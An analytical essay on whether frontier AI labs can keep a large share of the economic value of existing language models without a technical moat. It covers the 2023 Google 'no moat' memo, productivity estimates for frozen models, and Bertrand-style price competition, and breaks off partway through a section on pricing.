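# Could Today's Language Models Give the Leading AI Labs a Lasting Economic Advantage Without a Technical Moat?

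## What is the question, and what would count as a moat?

Large language models are programs that learn from trillions of words of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains models that are among the most capable available. Frontier labs spend heavily to make each model better than the last, and most people who discuss their prospects assume they must keep doing so. Some people doubt this because models good enough to change much of the economy already exist, and the owners of those models might become very rich even if nobody ever built a better one.

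### The argument and its gap

Edvin Berhane (2026) states the premise in *Model Maker Moats*: "Even if development halted today, there would be decades of elevated growth". Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, made a bolder claim on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He said that even if progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Collecting that data and training on it is arguably a kind of progress, so Bricken's stall is not a complete one. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, disagreed, and expected that if progress stalled in June 2025, AI would eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar employment. Models have improved a great deal since he wrote that.

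Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Language models that already exist can create very large economic value once people put them to use.
2. This value would arrive even if no one ever trained a better model.
3. So the companies that made the models could grow rich and powerful without any further technical advance.

Even if the first two steps hold, the third does not follow. Value creation is the total benefit a product brings, and value capture is the part the seller keeps as profit. Suppose a model drafts a contract that a firm would have paid $500 for, and the lab charges $2 for work that cost it $1.50. The model has created $500 of value, and the lab has captured 50 cents of it. The firm keeps $498 as consumer surplus, the benefit buyers get beyond the price they pay.

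People often guess what share of AI's economic benefit the labs will capture, so it is easy to overlook that the share needs explaining. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, and says that if AI companies took "just 25%" of it, they would earn more revenue than Microsoft and Google combined. That share would be $650 billion to $1.1 trillion, while a 2% share would be $52 billion to $88 billion, and the labs would have to pay their costs out of either amount. Their revenue therefore depends heavily on their share, which the size of the benefit does not determine. Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that the share depends largely on whether the labs can avoid selling a commodity.

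To keep a large share, a lab would need a moat, which is anything that keeps rivals from competing a firm's profits away for years. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory* (Will Daniel, 2023) quotes a 1999 article in which Buffett, the investor who made the word popular, told investors to care less about how much an industry will affect society than about how long a given company's advantage will last. A technical moat lies in the model or in the know-how to build it. Patents, cheap capital, brand and customers who find it hard to leave can all protect a firm whose product is no better than anyone else's. Fortune (2025) reported that the analyst Benedict Evans told a conference that the leading labs have only one of these, access to enormous amounts of capital.

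### How labs make and sell a model

Berhane lists three ingredients: algorithms, data and computing power. In pre-training, a lab has the model repeatedly predict the next token across some ten trillion tokens of text. A token is roughly a word fragment, and the industry measures and prices model use in tokens. Further training improves how well the model follows instructions and reasons. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control. The maker of an open-weight model lets anyone download the file, so any company may host the model and sell access to it.

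A lab trains each model once but runs it every time someone sends it a request. Running the trained model is called inference, and labs sell it in two main ways. Software developers connect their own programs to the model through an API (application programming interface) and pay by the token. Other customers pay a monthly subscription for a finished product such as ChatGPT or Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Narayanan and Kapur, most of OpenAI's revenue has long come from ChatGPT, while most of Anthropic's still came from its API in early 2026.

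The cost of serving one more unit, here mainly chips and power, is the marginal cost. Berhane writes the average cost as

$$ATC = \frac{FC}{Q} + MC$$

where $FC$ is the fixed cost of training, $Q$ is the quantity sold and $MC$ is the marginal cost. Take some invented numbers. Training costs $2 billion and a million tokens cost $1 to serve. A lab that sells a quadrillion tokens over the model's life has an average cost of $3 per million; a lab that sells ten times as many has an average cost of $1.20. So size helps. It does not by itself hold the price up, because the training money is already gone, and a rival with an equally good model gains from any sale above $1. If competition drives the price to $1.10, even the larger lab loses 10 cents on every million tokens once it counts training. Yet its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers and before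 research and training, is still positive, at about 9%.

High fixed costs usually protect a market's leaders, since a newcomer has to pay them too. Berhane doubts that they protect the leading AI labs, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling. One reason is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lab that sells its model's outputs is therefore also selling training data. The lag is the time a follower needs to match a capability the leader already has. The other quantity to watch is the switching cost, which is what a customer loses in money, time or quality by changing supplier. A short lag would matter less if this cost were high.

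### Three ways for progress to stop

"Even if progress stopped" can describe quite different scenarios. In each, better models stop arriving, but labs could still make inference cheaper, build better software around their existing models, and find new customers.

Under a technical ceiling, no lab can go beyond today's best models, but followers can still match them. The leader's edge in quality therefore lasts only until they catch up. All the labs save the cost of training the next frontier model, and they end up selling much the same thing.

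In a lone stop, one lab stops improving its models while the others continue. That lab also loses its lead after one lag, but then it falls further behind each year. Its income comes to depend on customers for whom an older model is good enough, and those customers have the most alternatives.

The effect of a shared stop, in which the leading labs stop or slow together, depends on whether the followers stop too. If they do, the gap between leaders and followers could stay fixed, and a technical advantage might survive without anyone working to renew it. The leaders would still compete with each other, and Narayanan and Kapur count at least three companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) whose frontier models perform similarly. If the followers carry on, they catch up as they would under a ceiling, but they could then overtake the leaders.

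The answer may well differ between these cases, which are easy to confuse. People who say today's models are enough to transform the economy tend to imagine every lab stopping development. But a lab deciding on its own whether to train another model has to consider stopping while its rivals continue, which would put it in a much less comfortable position.

### Three senses of "durable advantage"

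In the strictest sense, an economic advantage is profit above the cost of capital, which is the return investors could expect elsewhere at similar risk. If a lab has invested $100 billion in chips and training, and its investors could get 10% elsewhere, its first $10 billion of profit each year only matches that return. When economists say a firm has a moat, they normally mean it keeps earning more than this.

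Market share is a weaker sense, and a firm's share can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by usage or spending. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers traffic through the company's gateway, a service that passes requests from customers' software to many labs' models. In July 2026 the Chinese lab DeepSeek processed a quarter of all tokens there, more than any lab except Anthropic. But four open-weight labs, including DeepSeek, together accounted for only 8.6% of the spending.

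A lab might also use a few good years to acquire data centres, staff, cash and political connections, and keep them after its model has become ordinary. Berhane suggests that if selling models stops being profitable, their makers can become cloud providers and earn money from the computing power they have bought. A lab could also sell new shares while its valuation is high and keep the cash if the valuation later falls, leaving the new shareholders with the loss. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) observed in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing share sales at valuations that depend on frontier AI staying scarce and lucrative. This kind of lasting advantage may be the one that matters to anyone worried about the power of AI companies, and a lab could have it while failing the economist's test.

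### The Google memo of 2023

The phrase "no moat" entered the debate through a document that Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated there in early April 2023. He argued that Google was losing its lead to volunteers and academics who worked in the open. An anonymous person shared the document on a public chat server, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. They vouched for its authenticity but said they disagreed with it. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, called it the most interesting writing on language models he had seen in a while. Narayanan and Kapur know of no earlier prominent statement of the argument.

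Sernau was reacting to about six weeks of events. Meta had announced a model called LLaMA in late February, and somebody leaked its weights within about a week. Outsiders began to adapt it with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers to add to them, making the update up to several thousand times smaller. One such update cost around $100. In a chart that Willison reproduces, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the judge and ChatGPT's score was set at 100%. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 68%, and Vicuna, an adapted version that cost $300 to train, scored 92% three weeks later. Google's own chatbot, Bard, scored 93%. Sernau admitted that this way of grading was suspect. He also cited a test in which, more than half the time, human judges either preferred a $100 model called Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference, though counting the ties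 in Koala's favor makes it look better.

From this he concluded that Google had "no secret sauce", and that departing researchers would take any secrets it did have with them. He argued that customers would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were comparable in quality, and that very large models were slowing Google down because outsiders could improve small ones faster. He expected open alternatives to overtake OpenAI eventually. Meta was the one clear winner so far, he thought, because outsiders were improving its model for free. He wanted Google to publish the weights of some small models and try to own the ecosystem around them.

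Two months later, in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, the journalist Nilay Patel (2023) asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, about the memo. Hassabis said he thought it was real and disagreed with its conclusions, though he had not read it in detail. He raised commercial considerations and the danger of bad actors getting hold of powerful systems, but he was confident mainly because Google and DeepMind had a record of producing breakthroughs, which he expected to continue. That is a reasonable reply to Sernau, but the advantage Hassabis described would last only as long as a lab kept producing breakthroughs.

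Three and a half years on, Sernau looks right about the gap in quality. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) showed that closed models held the top four places on a widely used index in September 2026 and open models held the next four, about four months behind. Open models' progress took a long time to matter commercially. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the newsletter that had published the memo, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that no one did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025. But they judge that the newest Chinese open models can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business.

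Sernau was wrong about how it would happen. The strong open models of 2026 come from companies that train very large models, and hobbyists adapting small ones contributed little. Meta's Muse Spark Open, described in Nick Patience's *Patience on AI* (2026), has 816 billion parameters, more than sixty times as many as Vicuna, although it does run on two desktop computers, which is closer to what Sernau had in mind. Meta also doesn't look like the clear winner. It released a closed frontier model three days before the open one and, by Patience's account, makes no money directly from either.

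The prediction that people would not pay has done badly so far. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied traffic on OpenRouter, another service that passes requests to many models. According to MIT Sloan, they found that open models reached about 90% of the performance of closed ones and cost 87% less to run, but handled only a fifth of the tokens. Closed models took roughly 96% of the revenue, according to ITPro. On Vercel's gateway in July 2026, Anthropic alone collected 65% of the spending, at 4.4 times the average price of other labs' tokens. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects (2026), thinks that people whose work relies on coding agents will always pay more for the best one. Sernau's defenders can reply that he said "comparable in quality", and that buyers evidently do not find the open models comparable for their most valuable work. But if paying for a closed model shows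 that the open ones are not comparable, it is hard to see what could have refuted his prediction.

Whether open models have overtaken closed ones depends on the measure. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open models handled 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August 2026. That is one service, used by software teams who can switch models by editing a single line, so the share elsewhere may well be lower. Closed labs have also been competing in cheap models. *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (Village, 2026), a software vendor's analysis from October, found that an open model was the best buy at only 3% of price points, down from 41% in June.

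Patience argues that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share, which is probably the most defensible later version of the memo's argument. A lab may keep nearly all its customers and still be unable to charge them much if they could switch to a model that is almost as good.

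## How much would today's models change the economy if they never improved?

Existing models can probably create a great deal of value without further progress, but estimates of the amount differ by a factor of more than ten. Forecasters disagree about how much paid work the models can do and how much a firm gains when AI speeds up only part of its work.

### Why the effects would keep growing

Most people use only a small part of what the models can do. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) calls the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it the "capability overhang". OpenAI measured this gap by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working through a problem. According to the company's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a subscriber at the 95th percentile of its $20-a-month plan used seven times as many as the median subscriber, and the average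 OpenAI employee used fifteen times as many. Among people who used the company's enterprise product every month, 19% had never tried its data analysis tool and 14% had never tried reasoning.

Reasoning tokens measure effort, though, and the median subscriber may have fewer hard problems. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, thinks workers misjudge the tool by giving it tasks that are too small, such as web searches, or far too large, according to Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026). Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that talk of a gap seems to him a way for OpenAI to avoid admitting that its product lacks a clear fit with what people want. If he is right, some of the unused capability will stay unused however long people have to discover it.

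Even so, use is growing. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. People also seem to get better at using AI with experience. Anthropic (2026) found in March that more experienced users brought more valuable tasks to its model, Claude, and got successful responses more often. Some of that difference is selection, since people who get poor results from Claude are more likely to give up on it.

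The software around a model matters too. Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 found that when a customer's program sent Claude a single request through the API, Claude succeeded half the time at tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours. In conversations on Anthropic's own site, where people can correct mistakes as they go, the company extrapolated that success would fall to 50% at about 19 hours. This isn't a clean comparison, because people chose which tasks to bring to each. But it suggests that tools which check a model's work and send back corrections could make the model considerably more useful, even if the model itself never changed.

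Firms can also redesign their work, which takes longer. If a company gives its programmers an AI tool and changes nothing else, they may soon produce more code than its reviewers can read. The company gets the rest of the benefit only after it reorganises how it reviews code.

Finally, inference gets cheaper. Stewart reports that David Roodman and Luke Emberson, of the research group Epoch AI, found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter. Their colleague Jason Li estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million frontier-model agents at once. Working nonstop, those agents would supply as many hours a week as 140 to 720 million full-time employees, though there may not be demand for that much AI labour.

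There is a limit to what cheap inference can do for a model of fixed ability. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, a blog post, contains a simplified version of a model by the economist B. Jones. Let $\rho$ be the share of research tasks that AI cannot do, and let $\lambda$ be how many times more productive AI is than a person at the others. Productivity then rises by a factor of

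$$\frac{1}{\rho + (1-\rho)/\lambda}$$

If AI can do half the tasks in a project and is ten times as productive as a person at those tasks, the project goes 1.8 times as fast. If it is a hundred times as productive, the project goes 1.98 times as fast, and the speedup can't exceed 2 times however cheap inference becomes. Cheaper inference raises AI's relative productivity, $\lambda$, but only better models, better tools or redesigned work reduce the share of tasks left to people, $\rho$. With models frozen, most further gains would have to come from better tools and redesigned work.

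### Estimates that hold the models fixed

The most detailed such estimate comes from a research note Anthropic published in November 2025. The researchers had Claude read 100,000 anonymised conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours and cost $55 in wages, and AI cut the time by about 80%. The researchers matched the tasks to O*NET, a catalogue of the tasks in American occupations. They weighted each task by the share of the occupation's working time it fills and by the occupation's share of US wages, and counted no gain on tasks missing from their sample. They then assumed that the whole economy would adopt the autumn 2025 models over ten years.

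On these assumptions, labour productivity (output per hour worked) would grow by an extra 1.8% a year, roughly doubling its recent growth rate. After ten years, productivity would be about 20% higher than otherwise. The extra growth would then stop, because a model that never improves gives a one-off gain. The ten-year adoption period is also an assumption. If adoption took twenty years, the yearly boost would halve.

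The 80% figure is the weakest number here. Anthropic checked Claude's time estimates against 1,000 software tasks with recorded durations. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, close to the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. But this tests whether Claude can tell long tasks from short ones, which is little evidence of how much time AI saves. Transcripts also leave out the time users spend afterwards checking and finishing the work. Anthropic acknowledges that randomised trials have mostly found smaller savings (56%, 40%, 26% and 14%), and that in some cases AI slowed people down.

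Two months later Anthropic made some of these corrections itself. When its researchers multiplied each time saving by Claude's success rate on that task, the estimated gain fell from 1.8 points to 1.2 for website conversations and 1.0 for API traffic. They also considered bottlenecks, such as the hours a teacher still spends in the classroom after planning lessons faster. The effect of bottlenecks depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The first estimate implicitly set it at 1. At 0.5, where tasks depend on each other more, the gain fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 points before correcting for failures, and to 0.8 for conversations and 0.6 for the API after. At 1.5, where workers can concentrate on whatever AI speeds up, the gain before correcting for failures rose to between 2.2 and 2.6 points.

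The January report's estimate depends heavily on how rare tasks are treated, a choice the data did not settle. According to a footnote, the researchers counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations, and chose that threshold because it reproduced their earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year. If they had counted every task that appeared at least 15 times, the estimate would have been about 5 points a year.

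Acemoglu (2025) reached a far lower figure in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, using much the same theory. Both estimates rely on a version of Hulten's theorem, which calculates the gain to the whole economy by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. According to Windows on Theory, Acemoglu forecasts about 0.1% of extra GDP growth a year, while Goldman Sachs forecasts about 1.5%.

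A short calculation shows how the same theory can give such different answers. AI saves labour, and labour is only part of what production costs, so

$$\text{gain} = \text{share of work affected} \times \text{saving on that work} \times \text{labour's share of cost}$$

The low case below uses invented round numbers that give a result close to Acemoglu's. The other two columns use Anthropic's 80% and the share of paid working time that its result implies, about 11%.

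| | Low case | Anthropic's inputs, hours saved | Anthropic's inputs, its own formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of paid work affected | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| Saving on that work | 30% | 80% | 161% |
| Labour's share of cost | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Gain per year | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

The last column matches the 1.1% a year that Anthropic reports for total factor productivity, which is output from a given amount of labour and equipment. Anthropic expects firms to respond by investing in more equipment, which would raise the gain in output per hour to 1.8%.

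The 161% is the natural logarithm of 5, written as a percentage. Someone who finishes a task in a fifth of the time is five times as productive at it, and Anthropic's formula uses the logarithm of that ratio. This is correct if a worker who spent an hour a day on reports still does, writes five times as many, and the firm has a use for them all. If the firm wants only the same number of reports, the worker saves 48 minutes and the middle column applies. So about half of Anthropic's estimate depends on people wanting much more of whatever AI makes faster to produce. The rest of the gap with the low case comes from assuming that AI affects about twice as much work and saves nearly three times as large a share of the time spent on it.

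Acemoglu first circulated his paper in 2024, and Anthropic's sample dates from autumn 2025. Labs have since replaced the models that these estimates describe, so today's models would probably add more to the economy than either estimate implies, even if they never improved. Anthropic's estimate also leaves out faster scientific research and gains from reorganising firms. Its researchers note that reorganisation brought the largest gains from earlier technologies such as electricity and computing.

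Windows on Theory provides some upper limits. In Jones's model, fully automating an industry that makes up a fraction $x$ of the economy multiplies GDP by at most $1/(1-x)$. Software is about 2% of the economy, so automating all of it would add at most about 2% to GDP. Cognitive labour is perhaps 30%, and automating all of it would add at most a little over 40%. The post also treats AI as extra workers. Adding 10 million to an American workforce of 160 million would raise GDP by about 4%, and adding 50 million would raise it by about 18%. Li's chips could supply far more hours of work than 50 million people. But this method assumes that an AI worker can do anything a person can, and a frozen model might never be able to.

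### From finished tasks to finished products

Surveys of ordinary workplaces have found much smaller savings. In *Everybody's using AI. So why isn't productivity budging?*, Fisher (2025) reports a survey from the National Bureau of Economic Research in which AI saved 2.8% of working time, or about 13 minutes in an eight-hour day. Anthropic's inputs imply a saving of about 42 minutes once everyone has adopted the models. The gap could close as use spreads, or it could reflect time spent checking and rewriting, which doesn't appear in transcripts.

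Programming offers better evidence, because software companies log nearly everything their programmers do. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and the company reached its target in the tenth month.

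AI doesn't explain all of that. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, controlling for company-wide changes each month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was not statistically significant. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use, which seems fair, but the size of the gain remains uncertain.

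Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI, then kept rising as they used it more. Anthropic released three major models during the study, and AI users did not clearly pull further ahead of non-users after any of them. Perhaps, then, much of the gain came from people learning to use the tools, which they could keep doing even if the models never improved. The evidence is thin, though, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and the comparison would miss any improvement that reached the whole company at once. More productive people also accumulate more AI use, so their productivity may partly explain their heavier use, rather than the reverse.

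The gain was also larger in newer code. Output rose by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, and the 12% rise was too small to distinguish from chance. Many large firms run on old code, so they may gain less. The company also put no limit on how much AI its engineers could use, and He and colleagues think its results are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

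The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The company coped largely by having AI review code. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The rate at which developers later reversed changes stayed flat, which is somewhat reassuring, but He and colleagues did not measure the value of the extra code.

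*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) comes closer to measuring that. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and compares each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Agents that work alongside a programmer raised the number of lines written by 741%, but pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) by only 65% and releases by 20%. Across all the tools, including older autocomplete and newer agents that work unsupervised, commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

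The widely repeated contrast between a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases is slightly unfair, because only the commits figure includes unsupervised agents. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, notes that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for unsupervised agents because the agents cannot release software directly. Without them, commits rose by 140% and releases by 30%, which is still a large gap.

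Demirer and colleagues explain it with the same elasticity that Anthropic varied in its January report. They estimate a value of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that has to follow. At that level, extra code adds little unless people also review, finish and publish it, and even unlimited free code would raise output by only a finite amount. The estimate concerns successive stages of making software, so it can't be applied directly to a lawyer's or teacher's tasks. But it is far below the value of 1 behind Anthropic's 1.8 points, so the corrected range of 0.6 to 0.8 points looks like the most defensible of Anthropic's numbers for the models of 2025. Over ten years, that would leave output per hour about 6% to 8% higher.

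More of the gain is lost between an app's release and its use. New iPhone apps ran at 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025, and reached about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together got no more use in their first three months than before. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more attention to give them, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Their data also exclude the software that companies write for their own use, which could account for a good deal of the value.

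Demirer blames workflows that firms designed before AI existed. Eastwood reports that he recommends smaller teams and more effort on merging, releasing and maintaining software. The company that He and colleagues studied made a similar change when it moved much of its reviewing to AI. So bottlenecks needn't be permanent, and firms can ease some of them with the models they already have.

### Is the obstacle data or organisation?

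These studies describe AI as a tool that people use, whereas Bricken's five-year forecast for white-collar tasks was about AI doing the work by itself. On this view, the models are already clever enough but lack examples of how office work is done.

Some evidence supports the first half of that. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 completed about 70% of the 1,320 tasks in GDPval, its test covering 44 occupations, to the standard of an industry expert. A 30% failure rate is still far too high for a firm to stop checking the work. Infante shows why in *When Will AI Transform the Economy?*, using an imaginary translation company. Human translators charge $18,000 for a book of 5,000 sentences. The company could instead have a machine translate the book for almost nothing and pay people $6,000 to review it, plus the cost of redoing each wrong sentence. Or it could publish the machine's version unchecked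 and lose $50 of future business for every error.

If the machine gets half the sentences right, reviewing its work saves the company a little under 20%. If it gets 95% right, the saving is about 62%. Publishing unchecked becomes the cheapest option only when the machine is right about 97% of the time or more, and the need for human labour then suddenly drops to zero. If the model stopped improving at 95%, people would still have to read every page. Cheaper inference wouldn't help, because the machine's work already costs almost nothing. More training on translations might, which is why Bricken emphasizes data so heavily, but the model would then no longer be frozen.

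Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, doubt that most organisations are held back by a lack of intelligence or training examples. They accept that AI is transforming programming, but programming is a small part of the economy. Elsewhere, they argue, organisations are short of redesigned workflows, proprietary data, the authority to make decisions, and the political ability to overcome resistance. They think replacing a six-month-old model with the latest one helps an organisation little compared with any of these.

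Their main example is a tax authority that wants to use AI to detect fraud. A model can already read past files, compare declarations and pick out anomalies. But the authority must legally justify every decision against a taxpayer, who can then appeal. A better model would find somewhat more fraud but wouldn't speed up the appeals.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo also point to hospital records, which the United States spent $27 billion moving onto computers from 2009. More than a decade later, doctors spend about half their day completing those records and about a quarter of it with patients. Garicano and Saa-Requejo also cite the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the use of AI agents at less than 10% of activity in nearly every business function.

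The hospital example is weaker than it looks because the software of 2009 required doctors to type, and language models are unusually good at that kind of writing. OpenAI describes a Dutch doctor, Fleurique Franke, who uses ChatGPT to draft replies to patients in two clinics and estimates that it saves her a third of her time. OpenAI chose her as an advertisement, so her experience can't be taken as typical of doctors, but it shows a bottleneck that an existing model could relieve.

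The tax example is harder to answer, because more data might teach a model to write a justification that would survive an appeal, but somebody would still have to give it permission to issue the decision. Bricken could well be right about what the models could learn to do within five years and still overestimate how much of it organisations would let them do.

Both sides expect existing models to create enormous value, though Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect it to take longer. They believe the countries that do best will be those that reorganise to use what is already available.

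None of these estimates depends on who gets the money. Anthropic's productivity figure would be the same whether the company charged ten cents or forty dollars for an average conversation.

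## Why might the labs keep only a small part of the value?

When two sellers offer the same product, customers may pay little more than it costs to make, however much it is worth to them. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand made this argument in 1883, in a review of a book by Antoine Augustin Cournot, who had concluded that competing sellers could keep more of the value. Narayanan and Kapur think the market for inference fits Bertrand's model unusually well, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described it as a Cournot market. In an example worked below, three labs keep none of the value under Bertrand's assumptions and more than a third of it under Cournot's.

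### How identical models come to sell at cost

Suppose two labs have identical models. Each spent $2 billion on training and can serve a million tokens at a cost of $1. Customers want a quadrillion tokens in total. They buy from whichever lab is cheaper, and split their purchases evenly if prices are equal.

Suppose both labs charge $6 per million tokens. Each makes $2.5 billion on its half of the market, which leaves $500 million after training. If one lab cuts its price to $5.90, it takes every customer and makes $4.9 billion. The other lab now sells nothing, so it cuts to $5.80. They soon pass $5, below which half the market no longer repays the cost of training, but neither has a reason to stop there. With $p$ as the shared price, $c$ as the marginal cost and $Q$ as total sales, a lab that undercuts by a small amount $\varepsilon$ gains

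$$(p - \varepsilon - c)\,Q - \frac{(p - c)\,Q}{2}$$

This is positive whenever the margin $p - c$ is more than twice the cut, so at any price above cost, a small enough cut is profitable. The undercutting ends at $1, because charging less would lose money on every token and charging more would lose every customer.

Each lab has now lost its entire $2 billion. That money never affected the price because the labs had already spent it. Economists call this result the Bertrand paradox because it implies that two sellers compete as hard as a hundred would, yet real markets with two sellers seldom look like that.

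In Bertrand's model, a company that foresaw the price war would not pay to train a second identical model, and the first lab would then have the market to itself. The prospect of a price war therefore discourages newcomers, even though a price war would hurt labs that have already paid for training. How much protection this gives depends on the cost of entry, and followers can reach any given level of capability more cheaply each year. Some followers, such as Meta, also have reasons to release a model that earns them nothing directly.

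### How closely does inference fit the assumptions?

Bertrand's result requires identical products and equal costs. It also requires that each seller could serve the whole market, that buyers can compare prices and switch freely, and that sellers don't cooperate.

Narayanan and Kapur point to the hundreds of benchmarks on which frontier models cluster near the top, which let customers see how similar the models are. They contrast this with Apple, which avoids competing on measurable qualities such as processor speed and advertises that its products simply work. Open models have also come close to the frontier. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) reports that an independent evaluation placed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, near GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 when it came out. However, the strongest closed models kept an advantage in some comparisons,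 and results varied between tasks. The models are therefore not similar enough to fit Bertrand's model, which assumes that buyers have no preference between products.

The leading labs probably have similar costs. Narayanan and Kapur argue that new methods spread so quickly that labs spend similar amounts to reach a given quality. They expect costs to become even more alike if progress at the frontier slows, because inference costs differ less between labs than training costs do.

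Cooperation is harder to rule out in theory. Bertrand's sellers set their prices once, whereas labs post theirs publicly and compete in the same market every day. A few such sellers can keep prices high without ever discussing it, because each knows the others will retaliate if it cuts its price. Narayanan and Kapur think this highly unlikely for AI, since companies with models just below the frontier would take the labs' customers. Garicano and Saa-Requejo agree, and say that open-weight models put a ceiling on what the labs can charge. When they wrote, the most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. If Anthropic could charge 22 times as much and keep its customers, open-weight models were probably not limiting its prices very much.

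Some evidence suggests that labs undercut each other. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds a statistical break in the trend of API prices in May 2024, after which they fell faster, and attributes it to competition, citing a price war begun by DeepSeek and the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI launched that model in July, so the launch could have continued the price war but not started it. Falling prices also don't show that margins are falling, because the cost of inference has fallen too.

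Buyers seem less sensitive to price than Bertrand assumed, even though changing models can be as simple as editing a setting. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, found that large differences in price shifted demand only a little. It attributes this to customers staying with OpenAI and Anthropic for their most important work.

The assumption about capacity fits inference worst. Narayanan and Kapur think labs can serve the whole market, but accept that there is arguably a shortage of capacity today, which they expect to be temporary. Their conclusion therefore applies to a future market in which any large lab could serve its rivals' customers.

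### What a better model can charge

Bertrand's reasoning extends easily to unequal models. Let $v_f$ be what the frontier model is worth to a buyer for some job, and $v_r$ what the best rival model is worth for the same job. Several companies can supply the rival model, so it sells at its marginal cost, $c_r$. A buyer who chooses it gains $v_r - c_r$. A buyer who chooses the frontier model at price $p$ gains $v_f - p$, and will do so only if that is at least as much. The highest price the frontier lab can charge is therefore

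$$p = c_r + (v_f - v_r)$$

Suppose the frontier model is worth $10 to the buyer, the rival is worth $9, and each costs 50 cents to run. The lab can charge $1.50. Of the $9.50 the model is worth beyond its running cost, the lab keeps $1.00 as profit and the buyer keeps $8.50. The table shows what happens when only the rival changes. Without a rival, the lab could charge up to $10.

| Worth of the rival model | Highest frontier price | Lab's profit | Buyer's gain |
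|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | $10.00 | $9.50 | $0.00 |
| $5.00 | $5.50 | $5.00 | $4.50 |
| $9.00 | $1.50 | $1.00 | $8.50 |
| $9.90 | $0.60 | $0.10 | $9.40 |
| $10.00 | $0.50 | $0.00 | $9.50 |

The frontier model is equally useful in every row, but the lab's profit depends on its lead. A model can therefore transform its customers' work and still earn the lab nothing. If there is a technical ceiling, $v_f$ stops rising while $v_r$ keeps rising, and the lab moves down the table. Dwarkesh Patel raised this objection in a 2026 interview with Amodei, arguing that if a lab's margin depends on how good the alternative is, labs can stay profitable only by improving their models forever.

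A lab can also profit by being cheaper to run. If its own cost is $c_f$, its profit on each job is

$$(v_f - v_r) + (c_r - c_f)$$

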